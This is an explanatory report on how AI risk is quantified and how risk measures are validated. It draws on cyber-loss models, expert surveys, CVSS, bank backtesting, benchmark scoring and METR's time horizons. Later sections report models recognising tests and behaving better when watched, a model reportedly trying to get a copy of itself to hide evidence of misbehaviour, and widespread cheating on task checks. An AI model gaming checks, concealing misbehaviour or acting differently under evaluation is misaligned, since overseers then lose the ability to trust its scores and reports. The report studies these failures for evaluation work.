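P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

The vertical bar means "given", so an expert who estimates the second step assumes that the first has worked.

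Finally, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each input from that expert's range, and multiplies the values together. Repeating this thousands of times produces a spread of possible yearly losses. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the average of an expert's range is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose an expert thinks ten gangs most likely but considers anything from 4 to 70 possible. The weighted average is (4 + 4 × 10 + 70) / 6 = 19, almost twice the best guess. A long upper tail can therefore raise the expected loss a great deal, even if the expert considers such high values unlikely.

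### Results and spread

Murray and colleagues used the best AI results available in October 2025, about 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. At that level, AI increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest relative increase in amateur phishing. The estimates rose further for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task. The increases came mostly from more attackers in some scenarios, and mostly from more successful or more damaging attacks in others.

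The phishing result is odd, because neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive people. The simulated experts were told how well an AI could find software flaws and had to guess how well it could write a convincing email. Murray and colleagues list the lack of social engineering tests as a limitation. They also doubt that either benchmark is much help in estimating the size of ransoms, although the ransomware model links benchmark scores to ransom size.

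In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the expected loss. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI, which removed the long upper tail and lowered the average. At least part of the reduction therefore comes from how a language model expresses uncertainty rather than from any effect of AI on attackers.

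Murray and colleagues could compare human and simulated experts only on ransomware against small companies. The two groups' probabilities for the steps differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but the simulated estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total risk expected by the human experts could be more than ten times the simulated increase.

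The human experts' estimates had problems too. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert had ignored that figure. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI was. A few very high estimates pulled the human average for the total loss above the middle half of the simulated outcomes.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but they think the results can help set priorities. Even using the results to set priorities requires care, because eight of the nine scenarios rely on simulated experts that nobody has compared with human experts for those scenarios. The "current" AI in the calculations is also more than a year old, and newer models such as GPT-6 Astra are far better at hacking.

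### One uncertain input

The numbers in this example are invented. Gangs steal customer data from online shops, first without AI and then with it.

| Input | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 50 | 60 | 1.2 times |
| Attempts per gang per year | 40 | 60 | 1.5 times |
| Chance of success | 5% | 7.5% | 1.5 times |
| Loss per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1 times |
| Expected yearly loss | $20 million | $59.4 million | 2.97 times |

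No single input doubles, but together they nearly triple the loss. A test that measured only the chance of success would miss at least half of the effect.

Now suppose nobody knows how many attempts a gang with AI will make, and experts consider anything from 20 to 200 plausible. The other inputs stay the same.

| Attempts per gang with AI | Expected yearly loss | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
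| 20 | $19.8 million | About the same |
| 60 | $59.4 million | About 3 times |
| 200 | $198 million | About 10 times |

One input has a tenfold range, so AI could make no difference to losses or multiply them by ten. A headline figure of $59.4 million would not show this uncertainty.

The model is still useful for some decisions. A safeguard that cuts the chance of success by a third also cuts the loss by a third in every row, so it is better than one that cuts the chance by a quarter at the same cost. It is less clear whether the safeguard is worth $10 million a year, because it saves $6.6 million in the first row, $19.8 million in the second and $66 million in the third. If better evidence on the number of attempts is cheap, the company should get it before paying for the safeguard.

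When two inputs are uncertain, the range of the total also depends on whether they rise and fall together. Suppose the loss per success has a tenfold range as well. If the two inputs are independent, both will rarely be at their highest at once, and the total has a range of about 26-fold (10 to the power of √2, assuming bell curves on a logarithmic scale). If the same improvement in AI makes gangs both faster and more destructive, the range can approach a hundredfold.

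### Broader coverage with coarser numbers

SaferAI's method produces detailed results for a few chosen scenarios. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, covers more hazards in less detail. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, an assessor examines an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do (such as using the internet) and the parts of society it could affect. The assessor considers harm from incompetence as well as from skill, then traces paths forwards from the system to possible harms and backwards from harms to their causes.

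For the likelihood of a harmful scenario, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest the formula

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

Multiplying invented values of 50%, 4% and 5% gives a probability of 0.1%. The assessor puts the result into a broad band instead of giving an exact probability. If each band is a factor of ten wide, the assessor needs only a rough estimate. The bands also have defined odds, which avoids some of the confusion over what "unlikely" means.

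Murray and colleagues call this approach systematic but worry that it produces an overwhelming number of scenarios. Its broad bands can also hide useful improvements. A safeguard that reduces a risk from 0.6% to 0.4% prevents a third of the expected harm, but the risk may stay in the same band. Broad bands seem better suited to finding neglected hazards, while a detailed model seems better for choosing between safeguards once the hazard is known.

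Jackson and colleagues also describe a Bayesian network, developed by some of the same researchers, for estimating whether an AI-assisted cyber threat crosses a set limit. It includes attackers and also defences, which SaferAI's models mostly leave out. But the network can become very large. If an event depends on ten other things that can each be true or false, a full table of its probabilities needs 1,024 (2¹⁰) rows, and experts would have to fill in most of them by judgement.

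### What 272 experts expected

Researchers can also skip the steps and ask experts directly how bad things will get. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports an MIT-led survey of 272 AI experts from 37 countries, held in three rounds from September to November 2025. After each round, the experts saw the group's answers and reasons and could change their own. All three rounds were completed by 214 of them.

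The survey covered 24 risks. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period from 2025 to 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no further AI-specific safeguards, and once assuming that they would take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures.

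Without new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. These are the five with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm without new safeguards | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
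| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Pragmatic safeguards reduced the first and third figures to 12% and the figure for competition to 7%. Even then, none of the 24 risks fell below 5%. Environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power also stayed above 10%.

"Catastrophic" here can mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy. The definitions MIT FutureTech published required experts who expected several types of harm to use the highest level that any one type reached. Treating the first two thresholds as equivalent implies a value of $100,000 per death, whereas American regulators have typically valued preventing a death at around $10 million. At that rate, a million deaths would be as bad as losing $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial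 threshold.

The financial threshold is also fairly easy to reach. The question didn't restrict the harm to a single event, so an expert could reasonably count a type of fraud that costs $20 billion a year for five years. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. Because financial losses alone can count as a catastrophe, the 21% estimate for weapons and cyberattacks is not the probability of a million deaths.

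The confidence intervals can also mislead, because they show roughly how much the average might change if the researchers had asked a different group of similar experts, not how far those experts might be from the truth. Experts who volunteered for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other specialists, and each rated the risks closest to their own work. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also mention that forecasters in tournaments gave much lower chances of catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, though one tournament's definition of catastrophe required about 800 million deaths.

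Adding up the 24 percentages wouldn't give the chance of at least one catastrophe either, because the risks overlap. For example, an AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. But if all the other catastrophes happened only when the most likely one did, the total would be no higher than 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the experts for a combined probability.

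The survey is better evidence of what worries specialists than of how often disasters will happen. Its format also makes disagreements hard to resolve. If one expert puts the probability of a cyber catastrophe at 5% and another at 40%, they may disagree about AI, about how well power grids are defended or about what counts as a catastrophe. SaferAI's models at least separate some of these questions.

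### The case against a number

Critics of quantification can point to the missing loss history, which is also a problem for insurers. Rasmussen had never seen a reactor disaster, but he had records of how often pumps and valves failed, and hurricane modellers had a long record of storms. An AI model has no comparable parts. Touzet and colleagues point out that its internal structure results from training on data rather than human design, so developers can't look up the failure rate of each component. For the worst harms, experts have to estimate both the steps leading to them and how those steps fit together.

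Risk estimates can also leave out scenarios. SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios don't cover all cybercrime, let alone biological weapons or AI systems that escape human control. Kaplan and Garrick's extra line for "everything else" makes the gap visible but doesn't show how large it is. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in a workshop of 22 experts suggested that many current risk models give only a lower bound on risk. A lower bound can show that an AI model is too dangerous to release, but not that it is safe enough.

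Unlike pumps, human attackers adapt, which makes losses harder to estimate. Suppose gangs get into a company's network through a software flaw in 40% of attempts, and a patch cuts this to 10%. A model that includes only this route shows losses falling by three quarters. If the gangs switch to phishing and succeed 30% of the time, losses fall by only a quarter. Defenders adapt too, so a model that leaves out their response can overstate the risk. SaferAI's cyber models leave out new defences, on the assumption that attackers will adopt AI faster than defenders.

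A more detailed model looks more scientific, but each added step needs another estimate. The workshop participants warned that when those estimates are little more than guesses, the extra detail may give a false sense of accuracy. The Reactor Safety Study had a related problem, because its comparison with meteorites was much easier to remember than its uncertainties.

The main argument for giving numbers is that people who refuse to give them still have to make decisions. A company that releases an AI model has judged that the remaining risk is acceptable, whether or not it has written down a probability. Murray and colleagues argue that explicit estimates show exactly where people disagree. Someone who thinks that 200 ransomware attempts per gang is far too high can replace the figure and see how the result changes. A statement that AI will "significantly" help criminals contains no figure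 to replace. If a risk model predicts that losses will rise tenfold but they barely change over the next year, its makers have to explain why.

This reply is convincing for common cybercrime, where a wrong estimate has a fair chance of being detected. It is much weaker for a disaster that might happen once in a century, because ten years without one would fit a yearly risk of either 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Writing down the assumptions would still be worthwhile, since other experts could criticise them. But the final probability would deserve little trust, and a regulator who used it to decide whether a model belonged in an acceptable harm-based tier would be relying mostly on the experts' judgement.

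Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilistic estimates with fixed requirements for unacceptable events. They want the same for AI. A rule such as "the model must never have access to its own security controls" is useful even if nobody can estimate how often breaking it would lead to disaster. Guaranteeing what a model itself will do is much harder, because researchers can't yet explain its behaviour well enough.

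### What remains unsolved

The workshop participants didn't agree on the best structure for an AI risk model. If one group uses an event tree and another uses a Bayesian network for the same attack, their results are hard to compare. Cybersecurity has a shared list of attack steps, MITRE ATT&CK, but biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control have no equivalent.

Dependence between inputs is a more technical problem, and perhaps a more serious one. Most current models assume that the inputs are independent, but an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so the two steps should become easier together. A model with n inputs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might be related, which means ten pairs for five inputs and 45 for ten. Asking experts about every pair would be expensive, and their answers might be too uncertain to improve the model. SaferAI's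 network deals with part of this by linking the steps to the same benchmark results and using estimates for each step that assume the previous one succeeded.

Simulating experts with a language model would save money, but the model would then be estimating the risk from systems much like itself. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models might detect the purpose of the questions and give biased answers. They still think the approach deserves testing, because few people understand both AI and a specialised field such as virology. Professional forecasters could also be used, but nobody knows how well they can judge technical details such as how much AI helps with one step of a cyberattack.

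Several imperfect models may be more useful than one elaborate one. Two models might estimate the yearly loss at $50 million and $500 million, but both show that better passwords would prevent more damage than staff training. A company could then put passwords first without knowing which total is closer, but a regulator setting a limit on expected losses would need to know at least whether the higher figure was plausible. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest judging a model by its intended use and combining the results of models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. It is still an open question how to combine them for AI and how to explain the remaining disagreement to policymakers.

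The estimates also go out of date quickly. Workshop participants generally wanted modellers to update them after a major AI release, a new type of attack or a failed assumption, and not only on fixed dates. They doubted that the field had enough money and staff to keep up. The comparison with a world without AI is becoming harder to make, because new data on attacks without AI will become scarce as criminals use it for more of their routine work. Researchers may have to recruit people and test them with and without AI to measure the difference it makes.

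## How can an AI risk measure be validated?

SaferAI's estimates of cybercrime losses may be several times too high or too low, and nobody could tell from the estimates alone. The same is true of the grades and capability levels in earlier sections. To validate a measure, researchers look for evidence that could show it to be wrong. Four tests supply most of that evidence:

- If someone measures the same thing again, does the result stay the same?
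- If independent raters assess the same thing, do they agree?
- Does the score capture the concept it is supposed to capture?
- Does the score predict harm?

The first two tests concern reliability and the other two validity, so a measure can pass the first two and still be worthless. The fourth test is usually the most convincing, but it is also the slowest because someone has to wait for the harm to occur and count it. Investors, software engineers and banks have run some of these tests on their own measures.

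### Six ratings of the same companies

ESG ratings grade companies on their environmental, social and governance record, including pollution, treatment of staff and lobbying. By 2020, investors with more than $100 trillion in combined assets had promised to consider this information. Several agencies rate the same companies, so it is easy to check whether their ratings agree.

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among all the raters and equals 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.55. Researchers prefer an alpha of at least 0.8 and treat 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions.

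Berg and colleagues then worked out where the disagreement came from. They sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how much each agency's rating depended on each category. A rating is then roughly a weighted sum:

rating = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₄x₆₄

Here x is the company's score in a category and w is the weight the agency gives that category. Two agencies can differ in three ways.

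| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One agency considers lobbying and the other doesn't | 38% |
| Measurement | One judges labour practices by staff turnover, the other by court cases | 56% |
| Weight | Both consider the same things, but one cares more about lobbying | 6% |

Readers of the Future of Life Institute's index can apply their own weights to its domains. But if grades of AI developers resemble ESG ratings, differences in weights cause only a small part of the disagreement between raters. Readers can't correct for the rest, because they don't know what grade another panel would have given the same company for governance, for example.

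Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in the others too. This explained 15% of the variation in category scores, even after allowing for the company and the category. The institute's panel could easily have the same habit, since the same people grade a company's safety research and its openness. To find out, the institute could have different people grade each domain and check whether a company's grades then differ more from one another.

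A rating can be useful even when agencies disagree about it. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that ESG scores are noisy but still informative, especially about stock returns. Agencies also disagree partly over values, because they have different ideas of what a responsible company is. Several agencies can also agree on a rating that is wrong, as investors learned in 2008 from highly rated mortgage bonds.

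### Severity scores for software flaws

Security teams often have thousands of known software flaws and need to decide which to fix first. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. To score a flaw, a rater answers eight questions. Four are about how easy an attack is, three are about the damage, and one, called "scope", is about whether the attack can affect anything beyond the flawed component.

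Each answer has a fixed number. In version 3.1, if the attack stays within the component, the formula is

ease = 8.22 × V × K × P × U

damage = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

score = ease + damage, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10

V depends on whether the attacker can attack over the internet, K on how complicated the attack is, P on the access it requires, and U on whether a victim has to do something, such as open a file. C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity (which is lost when attackers change data) and availability.

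Suppose a flaw lets anyone on the internet read all of a program's data. Ease is 3.89 and damage is 3.60, so the score is 7.5, in the "High" band (7.0 to 8.9). If the rater decides that a victim must click on something first, U falls from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score falls to 6.5, which is "Medium".

Raters often disagree about this kind of question. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to rate four flaws each. One flaw let an attacker plant malicious code on a web page, where it would run when a victim visited. The official guidance counts visiting the page as an action by the victim, but only 58% of the raters chose that answer. Raters also split about 60 to 40 on scope for every flaw where Wunder and colleagues compared their answers.

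Years of experience with CVSS didn't make raters more accurate. Consulting the official documents did, but 30% of raters had never read them. One rater deliberately gave a wrong answer to lower a score to what seemed reasonable, so the rater's own judgment, rather than the formula, determined the score.

Individual participants were also inconsistent over time. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68% of those gave different severity levels. Since each person rated four flaws, the share of individual ratings that changed may be much smaller. Of the 196 users, 85% considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful. Both opinions can be right, because an inconsistent score may still sort thousands of flaws better than no score would. The version of CVSS published in November 2023 dropped the scope question.

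Whether CVSS measures the right concept depends on what people use it for. FIRST, the organisation that maintains it, stresses that it measures severity, not risk. A very severe flaw may pose little risk if no attacker exploits it. Even so, 56% of the users in the study by Wunder and colleagues included CVSS in their risk assessments.

FIRST also maintains a measure of the missing part, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which became publicly available in 2021. Each day, a computer model trained on records of real attacks estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, so anyone can check the predictions a month later.

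FIRST has published such a comparison for October 2023. A team that fixed every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have fixed about 57% of all flaws. It would have covered 82% of the flaws that attackers exploited, but only 4% of its fixes would have been for exploited flaws. A team that fixed every flaw with an EPSS probability of at least 10% would have fixed fewer than 3% of all flaws, and 65% of its fixes would have been for exploited flaws. But it would have covered only 63% of the exploited flaws, so using EPSS saves a lot of work but misses more of them. EPSS also doesn't measure how much damage an attack would do.

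AI capability levels resemble CVSS, which rates the severity of software flaws, more than EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit them. Capability levels describe what could happen if someone used a model for harm, and nobody has the records needed to predict how often that will happen. EPSS came 16 years after CVSS and was possible because attackers exploit thousands of flaws and defenders can observe the attacks.

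### Counting a bank's bad days

Every day, banks estimate how much they could lose on their trading. A one-day "value at risk" of $10 million at 99% confidence means the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in 100. The estimate partly determines how much capital the bank must hold, so the bank has a reason to underestimate the risk.

Regulators therefore compare the estimates with the results. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set out the method for banks in many countries. A supervisor looks at the last 250 trading days and counts the "exceptions", the days on which the loss was larger than the estimate. A correct model should have 2.5 on average. If each day is independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions is

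P(k) = [250! / (k! (250 − k)!)] × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

The count puts the bank into one of three zones. The table also shows the chance of each zone for a bad model, where losses exceed the estimate on 3% of days instead of 1%. The last column has the multipliers for required capital in the current rules, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS).

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Chance for a correct model | Chance for the bad model | Capital multiplier |
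|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 89.2% | 12.8% | 1.50 |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 10.8% | 65.1% | 1.70–1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 22.1% | 2.00 |

About one correct model in nine falls outside the green zone by chance, and about one bad model in eight stays inside it. No single limit avoids both errors, so the Basle Committee chose a middle zone in which the penalty rises with each exception and the bank can explain its exceptions. The Committee preferred this imperfect rule to relying entirely on the supervisor's judgement.

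The count also treats a loss slightly above the estimate the same as one that ruins the bank. The calculation assumes that exceptions are independent, although bad days tend to cluster in a crisis.

An AI company could use the same method for common, fairly minor failures. Suppose it predicts before release that its agent will do something unauthorised in no more than 1% of long tasks. After release, reviewers check 250 randomly chosen long tasks from ordinary use. If they find ten or more failures, the prediction was almost certainly wrong. If they find three, the prediction has passed a test it could have failed. Most safety scores are not known to have passed such a test.

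The method fails for disasters that might happen once in a century, because collecting 250 yearly observations takes 250 years. It is also hard to tell whether AI incidents are independent. About 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a reviewer would have to decide whether to count that as one exception or 700.

### Scoring the benchmarks themselves

AI benchmark designers can also look for weaknesses before any harm occurs. BenchRisk, which grew out of problems with MLCommons' trial benchmark, scores benchmarks on how well they guard against misleading users. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* lists 57 ways a benchmark can fail and 196 precautions against them, all drawn from 26 benchmarks.

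Each failure has a severity s between 0 and 1, estimated by experts. BenchRisk assumes that it will certainly happen unless the benchmark's designers have done something about it. If a precaution reduces the likelihood by a fraction a and the severity by a fraction b, the benchmark earns

points = s − s(1 − a)(1 − b)

For example, developers may be able to run a benchmark as often as they like and keep adjusting their model until it does well. This failure has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate restricts repeated runs, and BenchRisk counts this as reducing the failure's likelihood by 70%, so AILuminate earns 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.56 points. BenchRisk then converts the points for all failures of one kind into a score from 0 (no protection) to 100 (protection against every known failure).

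The five scores measure a benchmark's correctness, its consistency, how fully it covers its subject, how easily users understand its results, and how long those results stay meaningful. AILuminate had the highest average, 74, and its weakest area was coverage, at 51. Every benchmark had a significant weakness in at least one area.

Longevity was by far the most common weakness. Half of the 26 benchmarks scored 5 or less out of 100 on it, mostly because their designers had published the questions. AI developers can then train on them, deliberately or by accident. But publishing the questions also lets other researchers repeat the test and find mistakes in it. Keeping them secret helps the scores stay meaningful for longer, but it limits outside checking and requires more trust in whoever runs the benchmark.

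BenchRisk is itself a measure, so it should be tested in the same ways. Five of its developers independently scored one benchmark, a test of social bias called BBQ. All five agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.53, usually considered moderate. BenchRisk's other scores come from two reviewers who discussed each benchmark until they agreed, which should remove some careless mistakes.

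To test whether the longevity score predicts anything, BenchRisk's developers looked at how fast AI systems had caught up with humans on seven benchmarks. The one benchmark with a high longevity score had gone longest without AI systems matching humans, but the developers admit that seven is far too few for a conclusion. They also found no correlation between BenchRisk's scores and those of BetterBench, an earlier scheme for rating benchmarks. They think the two schemes measure different things, which is plausible, but we would also expect no correlation if one of them measured very little.

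Some of BenchRisk's developers also worked on AILuminate, the benchmark it ranked first. AILuminate's high score for longevity seems deserved, because it keeps its test questions secret. But BenchRisk mostly records whether designers have taken a precaution, and the 70% figure in the example is an expert's guess at how well the precaution works. Future scores will rely on designers' own statements about their precautions.

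### When a model recognises the test

All of these checks assume that the thing being measured behaves the same in a test as in ordinary use. An AI model that can tell the two apart may behave better in the test.

People who test models say this is already a problem. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR in autumn 2026 that models are so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

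This evidence comes from observation and from experts' warnings. It shows that models sometimes recognise tests, but not how much their behaviour changes as a result. The effect on a safety score could be large, however. Let b be the share of tasks in which a model misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and r the share of tests it recognises. If it always behaves well when it recognises a test, the measured rate is

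measured rate = (1 − r) × b

The figures in this table are invented.

| Model | Misbehaves when it suspects nothing | Recognises tests | Measured misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 4% | 50% | 2.0% |
| Second version | 4% | 90% | 0.4% |
| Third version | 6% | 95% | 0.3% |

The third version is the most dangerous and has the best score. Repeating the test would give 0.3% each time, and independent evaluators using similar tests would agree, so neither check would reveal the danger. The score would pass the first two tests of a measure but fail the third and probably the fourth.

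A test could also make a model look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use. A model that mistakes a real computer for part of an exercise may attack it, even though it would have left the same computer alone in ordinary use. An evaluator who knows only that a model recognises tests therefore can't tell whether to adjust its score up or down.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models appear to misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since the models may have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell whether its models had improved or were hiding their misbehaviour, and an ordinary test before release doesn't give them that access.

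Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current models don't cheat in order to pursue some long-term goal beyond the task. That makes the most alarming explanation for a good score less likely for today's models. But a company that wants to know how often its agent will delete a customer's files still can't rely on the test result.

### How METR's time horizon reached its ceiling

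METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. It expresses an agent's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records their times. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

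P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the human time for a task, k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. With h = 2 hours and k = 1, the agent would succeed 80% of the time at half-hour tasks and 20% of the time at eight-hour tasks.

The time horizon measure did fairly well when METR (2026) repeated it on several models in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. These are large differences, given that the models were the same. But with the new tasks, time horizons had been doubling every 131 days since 2023, so an error of 55% equals less than three months of progress. The measure can therefore show a trend over several years, but it can't reliably rank two models released within a few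 months of each other.

The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing an AI system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

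The bigger problem appeared as models improved. If an agent completes nearly all the tasks, METR can't tell how long a task must be for the agent to fail half the time. METR had few very long tasks, and in May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

GPT-5.6 Sol made this much worse by cheating more than any public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. METR got very different results from the three obvious ways of handling such attempts.

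| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. A few tasks can have a large effect on the estimate. Suppose a set has ten very long tasks, and the model solves three without cheating, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate on these tasks is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (3 of 6) if METR excludes the tasks it cheated on, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is then shorter than these tasks, equal to them or longer, respectively. In the last case, the set may not have any longer tasks with which to measure how much longer the horizon is.

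METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours. This makes sense for measuring what a model can do without cheating, but a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It instead judged from OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors.

In November, METR released an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that they "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, mentions a task in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff didn't consider any of the resulting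 evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks can measure more capable models, but people have to judge the results, so METR will need to check whether its judges agree.

### Do time horizons predict real work?

Another test is whether agents do as well at real work as their time horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October figures imply a 50% time horizon of only a few hours, whereas METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June was 11.3 hours.

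In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes such figures as proof that forecasts based on METR's chart badly exaggerate what AI can do. He blames researchers' preference for tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, since real work is messier.

METR has said much the same about its own tasks, and it warns that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean that AI can do eight hours of a professional's ordinary work. Naam's criticism therefore applies more to people who extrapolate from the chart than to the measure. OpenAI's figures are also estimates, and its researchers may judge success and task length differently from METR. Success rates varied by type of work, from 25% for writing certain kinds of code to 79% for monitoring training runs, so no single time horizon would describe all of it.

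On the evidence so far, time horizons seem to predict whether success outside the test will rise or fall, but not how high it will be. Even a perfect forecast of research work would not predict harm, which also depends on who uses a model, for what, and with which safeguards.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them to control the economy. People now usually take Goodhart's law to mean that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Berg and colleagues worry that a chief executive whose pay depends on one agency's ESG rating may "hit the target" but "miss the point".

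METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol is a documented case of a measure breaking down in this way. METR uses automatic checks to decide whether an agent has completed a task. Passing a check was good evidence that earlier, weaker agents had done the work. Developers now train models on large numbers of tasks with similar checks and reward them for passing. A model trained this way may learn to do the work or to pass the check by other means. GPT-5.6 Sol passed checks without doing the work so often that the same set of attempts gave a time horizon of either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on whether those passes counted as successes.

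Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the discrepancy in METR's results to a bathroom scale that shows someone weighing 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 pounds in boots. The comparison conveys the size of the discrepancy well, but such a scale is broken, whereas METR's test had worked well enough on models that cheated less.

Training is a likely but unproven cause of the cheating. METR believes that the wording of the instructions also affects how often a model cheats. There is no sign that OpenAI set out to improve this particular result. Training on tasks that merely resemble those in a measure can distort the measure's results, so keeping METR's own tasks secret wouldn't have been enough to prevent the problem.

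Longer tasks can keep agents from reaching a test's maximum score, but they don't prevent misleading scores. Evaluators have to check how an agent got its result, as METR does using both software and human reviewers. They can also replace tests once developers have learned to do well on them, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety does with its car tests in the US, though each replacement makes it harder to compare new results with old ones.

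### Which tests have AI measures passed?

No AI risk measure described so far has clearly passed all four tests. In the table, "little tested" means that there appears to be no good published evidence either way.

| Measure | Repeated measurements agree | Independent raters agree | Captures the concept | Predicts harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident severity levels | Little tested | Partly: a tool and a human differed on about 20% of incidents | Partly: weak for psychological harm | Not their purpose |
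| AILuminate grades | Partly: chance can change a grade | Little tested | Partly: one-message conversations only | Never faced |
| Developer grades | Little tested | Little tested | Partly: they also reward disclosure | Never faced |
| Capability levels | Little tested | Failed for cyberattacks: companies use different definitions | Capability yes, risk no | Never faced |
| SaferAI's loss estimates | Little tested | Failed: human and simulated experts differed up to tenfold or more | Yes in principle | Never faced |
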